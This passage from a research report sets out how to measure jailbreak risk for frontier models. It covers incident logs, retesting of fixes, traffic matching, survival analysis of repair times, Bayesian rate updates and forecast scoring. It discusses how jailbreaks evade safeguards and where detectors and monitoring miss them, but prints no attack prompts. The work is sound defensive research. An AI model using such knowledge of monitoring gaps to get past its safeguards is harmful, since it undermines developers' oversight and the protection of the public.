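| Reach (F) | Forum posts and votes from 2023 | Accounts trying a known attack, day by day | Developers |
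| Exposure time (τ) | Anthropic's estimate of 1 to 10 days for quick fixes | Daily tests from publication until the attack fails | Developers, and outside testers for public attacks |
| Attempts (a) | 832 banned accounts, for hacking only | Investigated accounts matched with criminal cases | Developers, police and intelligence agencies |
| Success with safeguards | A 24-person planning trial and single-attempt tests | Trials in which novices use the guarded model, with and without a public attack | Developers, AISI and research groups |
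| Success without safeguards | The same trial and expert forecasts | Longer trials with an unguarded model | Developers, AISI and research groups |

### A minimum incident log

Developers hold most of these records. A log with eight entries per attack would be enough to estimate the publication rate and the exposure time, and would help measure success with safeguards in place. Estimating reach requires a separate daily count of the accounts that try each attack.

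| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Found | The day the finder first got the attack to work |
| Reported | The day the developer received a report |
| Published | The day a working prompt became openly available |
| First seen in traffic | The earliest use in stored conversations, including those from before publication |
| Fixed | The first day the attack failed on every platform |
| Re-tested | The date and result of every later test |
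| Breadth | The share of a fixed set of dangerous questions that the attack gets answered |
| Loss of answer quality | How far the answers fall short of an unguarded model's, question by question |

The gaps between the dates are as useful as the dates. Suppose someone finds an attack on March 1 and posts it on April 10, the developer fixes it on April 15, and a search of old conversations shows it was first used on March 20. The exposure time, from posting to fix, is five days, but someone had used the attack three weeks before it was posted. Without the date of first use, the attack would appear unused before April 10.

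A log should record answer quality separately for each question, because an average can obscure large differences between questions. In Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons questions, passing answers scored between 59% and 109% of the unguarded model's average, depending on the question. The log should also record the quality of a typical answer, not only the best one. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates the capability gain lower when an attack produces many answers and the user needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

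Combined scores are a poor substitute for these entries. 0DIN runs a bug bounty program that it says receives hundreds of AI vulnerabilities each month. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores an attack using a weighted sum of the share of vendors affected (25%), the share of models affected (15%), the share of subjects the attack can be adapted to (30%) and the fidelity of the answers (30%). The example attack works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, and scores 6.95 out of 10. An attack that worked on the same vendors and models and on every subject, but with 47% fidelity, would get almost the same score, though a novice might find its answers useless.

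Ratings also become outdated. According to Tom's Hardware, a zero for capability gain on the Frontier Model Forum's scale may not mean the same thing in 2028 as in 2026, because the tools used for comparison will have changed. Anyone with the underlying entries can recalculate an old rating.

A shared log need not contain the attacks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them by one standard, notify every affected developer and publish the frequency, severity and time to fix for each model. FLARE-AI, a tool released in July 2026 by researchers from several American universities, already provides part of this system. It sends reports about AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, whose intrusion records supplied the software data from the 1990s, but it still depends on developers choosing to take part.

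### Testing old attacks again

The "fixed" date requires a test, because a deployed fix may not work. One failed attack isn't enough evidence, since a model's answers vary. If an attack still succeeds 20% of the time, five attempts will all fail about a third of the time. The chance that every attempt fails drops below 5% only at 14 attempts.

A developer could run every logged attack daily until it fails, then monthly and after each update, in case a later change makes it work again. Before a release in 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on about 10,000 examples, made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 biology questions, and its safeguards blocked 99.7% of them. A high score on old attacks shows that old fixes still hold, but it doesn't measure resistance to new attacks.

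Repeated tests lose value if the developer trains on them. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for that reason, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back. Test sets also need updating to stay current, but changing them every month would make it impossible to measure a trend. MLCommons (2026), an organization that develops shared AI benchmarks, plans to revise its classification of jailbreaks as new ones emerge while keeping results comparable over time. Evaluators could do both by keeping a fixed set of attacks, reporting its results separately, and adding new attacks alongside it.

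Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing to periodic testing because a developer that tests periodically has to guess what happened between tests. Periodic testing also makes repair dates uncertain. If testers run an attack weekly and it works on day 7 but fails on day 14, the fix could have come at any time in that week, and recording day 14 as the repair date overstates the exposure time by three or four days on average.

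### Watching for known attacks in traffic

Outsiders cannot easily observe reach. Piet and colleagues write that the most accurate way to test a jailbreak detector over time would be on providers' own traffic, but that privacy restrictions prevent it. However, a developer can search its own traffic and publish only daily totals.

The developer would compare incoming requests with each logged attack and count the accounts that send a close copy. It should keep counting after the fix, because people who haven't heard that the attack no longer works will still send it, and their failed attempts show how far it would have spread without the fix.

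General jailbreak detectors are less suitable for this because jailbreaks are so rare in ordinary traffic that most alerts would be false, even at a setting that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless requests. At that setting, Piet and colleagues' weekly retrained detector missed only 0.2% of jailbreaks, while an existing detector called PromptGuard missed 13.1%. Matching a particular prompt should produce far fewer false alarms. An analyst might subtract the matches that occurred before publication, but some of those could be private use of the attack, so somebody has to read a sample of them.

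Counts of users who have tried the attack over time would give the shape of the S-curve, including the number of days until half of all eventual users have tried it. If dangerous users look harder for attacks than hobbyists do, they will try them sooner, but the counts would not show this because they don't identify which users meant harm.

### When some attacks haven't been fixed yet

Suppose a developer has logged eight published attacks. It fixed five of them, on days 2, 3, 5, 9 and 14 after publication. The other three still worked when testers last tried them, on days 4, 20 and 30. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the worked data in this section.)

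The three unfixed attacks are censored observations, meaning that no one has yet observed a fix. Dropping them leaves five repair times with a median of 5 days, which is too short because the attacks that take longest to fix are the most likely to still be open. Counting them as fixed on the day of the last test gives a median of 7 days, which is also too short.

The Kaplan–Meier method uses each unfixed attack for as long as testers followed it. On every day when a fix occurs, it multiplies the share still working by the fraction of attacks under observation that survived that day:

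S(t) = product of (1 − fixed/under observation) over all repair days up to t

| Day | Under observation | Fixed | Share still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 87.5% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 60% × 3/4 = 45% |
| 14 | 3 | 1 | 45% × 2/3 = 30% |

The attack last tested on day 4 counts as still working on days 2 and 3 and then leaves the calculation, so only five attacks are under observation on day 5. The share still working first falls below half on day 9, so the median is 9 days. With only eight attacks, though, a standard 95% interval for this median starts at 3 days and has no upper limit.

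The method assumes that attacks that drop out of observation would have lasted about as long as those that remain. This is reasonable if the day-4 attack has no later data only because it is four days old, but not if testers gave up on attacks that looked impossible to fix or lost interest in ones that barely worked.

An analyst who fills the log with attacks that work today will include too many long-lived ones. If repair times are exponentially distributed with a mean of five days, the attacks working on a given day will last ten days on average from publication to fix.

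Software researchers face the same difficulty. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in software vulnerability research, finds that the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The stable median is informative, but it covers only cases that were fixed. In separate data on reports sent in bulk to outside maintainers, only 5 to 26% led to a fix, so a median fix time for that data would leave out most of the reports.

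### Updating the publication rate

A developer can start with a rough guess of the publication rate and use the log to correct it. Bayesian updating expresses the guess as a probability distribution, called a prior. A gamma distribution is a convenient prior when the data are counts of random events, because its two parameters can be interpreted as a count of past events and the length of time over which they were observed.

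Suppose the prior is worth one publication in 20 days, or about 18 a year, close to the ceiling from the clean red-teaming result. The developer then logs three publications in 90 days. Updating means adding the counts and adding the times:

(1 + 3)/(20 + 90) = 4/110 per day, or about 13 a year

The 90 days of data alone would give an estimate of 12 a year, so the prior has changed it only slightly. The uncertainty is still large, with a 90% interval of 4.5 to 26 a year.

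A more confident prior would change the estimate much more. If the developer had started with a prior of one publication in 200 days, the same three events would give 4/290 per day, or 5 a year. Anyone who reports such an estimate should therefore include the prior, and preferably a second estimate from a less favorable prior. Ranges from software records can suggest priors, but the developer has to choose how many days of evidence the prior counts as.

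The two estimates together give availability, which depends on the mean exposure time, not the median. The five fixed attacks have a mean of 6.6 days, which at 13 attacks a year would put availability at 21%. With the unfixed attacks included, the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve up to day 30 is 13.8 days, and the true mean is presumably longer because an estimated 30% of attacks still work at that point. Availability is then about 40% or more. The ceiling in the worked example corresponds to 26%, so a developer that left its unfixed attacks out of the estimate would wrongly believe it was safe.

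### What the log would miss

A count of known attacks misses those that their users keep private. Comparing two independent lists of attacks can give a rough estimate of how many are missing, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose bounty hunters report 12 different attacks in a year and hired vendors find 6, of which 3 are also on the bounty list. The bounty hunters found half of the vendors' attacks, which suggests that they found half of all attacks. The total would then be 24, of which 15 are known and 9 are not. But easy attacks tend to turn up on both lists, which makes the estimate too low, and an attack that a criminal group guards well may have no chance of appearing on either.

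CNAS writes that US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. This case might have helped calibrate the model, but the public accounts don't specify whether the researchers independently found the same method or found different ones. If they found the same method, others could probably find it too, while different methods would mean that Fable 5 had many weaknesses.

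Outsiders don't see most reports to Anthropic's bounty program for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because its secrecy terms cover even resolved jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 pays nothing but requires no secrecy agreement and lets finders publish at an agreed time. A researcher comparing public reports in the two domains could easily mistake the effect of these rules for a difference in safeguards.

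Private reports also may not be a reliable guide to exposure time. Anthropic's timeline for responding to a jailbreak depends partly on whether the jailbreak is widely known. A developer may reasonably take longer to fix a vulnerability that only one trusted tester knows how to exploit, so its average repair time for bounty reports could overstate how long a public attack would keep working.

Developers have reasons to make their own figures look good. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade severity themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and lose reputation when they acknowledge a universal jailbreak. A written record can also help plaintiffs prove negligence, so a developer may prefer not to acknowledge a report. These incentives could change the estimates a lot even if no one made up a number. If the developer in the example classified its three unfixed attacks as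 too narrow to count, the median would drop from 9 days to 5. Jailbreakers who want attention and companies that sell protection have the opposite incentive. *SoK* grades evidence partly by whether the result was measured by an independent group, the organization using the defense or its vendor, and an incident log could record the same information.

Safeguards also change while the developer is collecting data, so old log entries may describe a system that no longer exists. One remedy is to give those entries less weight. Suppose that after the 90 days with three publications, the developer installs a new classifier and sees no publications in the next 90 days. Updating without a discount gives 4/200 per day, or 7.3 a year. If the developer first halves the weight of everything before the change, it gets 2/145 per day, or 5.0 a year. The choice of one half is a judgment, so the developer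 should fix the rule before seeing the data to avoid selectively discounting its bad quarters.

### Scoring a forecast

A developer that forecasts availability can check its forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. It subtracts each day's outcome (1 if a public attack worked, 0 if not) from that day's forecast probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all days.

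Suppose it forecasts 15% for each of the next 90 days, the middle of the range that Anthropic gave in 2025, and a public attack works on 27 of them. The score is

0.3 × (0.15 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.15 − 0)² = 0.2325

The best constant forecast, 30%, would have scored 0.21, and a constant forecast of zero would have scored 0.30. The developer's forecasts were too optimistic, but they were more useful than forecasting zero every time.

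Ninety days of results provide less evidence than ninety independent tests would, because one unfixed attack can cause a run of bad days. In the worked example with 17.6 attacks a year and five-day fixes, a working attack is available on an average of 21% of days, but the standard deviation across 90-day periods is about 9 percentage points. A 90-day period at 30% would therefore be unremarkable even if the 21% average were exactly right.

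Forecasts about single attacks avoid this problem. Suppose the developer had given each attack in the log an 80% chance of being fixed within five days. The attack last tested on day 4 can't be scored yet. Of the other seven, three were fixed in time and four were not, for a Brier score of 0.38. A forecast of 50% for each would have earned a better score of 0.25.

Anthropic's forecast was one day in five to ten, "or less", and by its own count the outcome was zero days. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 on that record and one of 10% scores 0.01. But "or less" also covers every lower figure, so the forecast could have failed only by being too optimistic. Stating both an expected value and a limit would have been more informative.

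### Whether to put a number on the risk

In the same 2025 report, Anthropic argued that confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe were not feasible because there are no solid real-world statistics on AI helping people build weapons of mass destruction. It instead adopted a largely qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way.

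Clymer and colleagues call their uplift equations a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but believe that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also advise caution about any safety case that depends heavily on the model's details.

The worked example gives Anthropic's position considerable support. Changing the repair time from two days to ten raises the expected total from 0.155 to 0.265 successes a year, a factor of 1.7. If experts think there could be anywhere from 1 to 100 attempts a year instead of 10, the total with a five-day repair time ranges from 0.02 to 2.0. Perfect records of publication and repair would hardly narrow that hundredfold range, and a developer that wanted to pass could assume few enough attempts to do so.

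But many decisions don't depend on the number of attempts. Cutting repairs from five days to two lowers expected successes by 23% whether there is one attempt a year or a hundred, because expected successes are proportional to attempts at either repair speed. A model can therefore help a developer choose between faster repairs and a larger bounty even when it can't show that either is enough. A qualitative standard still involves quantities. Two people can agree that an obstacle is significant while one imagines public attacks on 1% of days and the other on 30%, and they will discover the disagreement only after something goes wrong.

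It seems best to forecast and score what logs can measure, and to present harm as a range of scenarios with stated assumptions. Anthropic in effect did the first part when it forecast availability.

A few years of honest logging could establish the publication rate and the exposure time, and therefore the availability, at least for attacks that become public. Traffic counts could determine the shape of the reach curve. Red-teaming can measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and trials can measure how much a model helps novices with planning or with harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

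In Clymer and colleagues' model, experts estimate the number of attempts, the time people invest, the damage from a success and the chance of success without AI. Data on bans and criminal cases may eventually replace some of those estimates for hacking, where attacks are common. They probably won't for biological weapons, because nobody can ethically run the full trial and real attempts are too rare. Under the rule used for clean red-teaming results, it would take more than 13 years without a success to show from history alone that successes stay below the example's ceiling of 0.22 a year.
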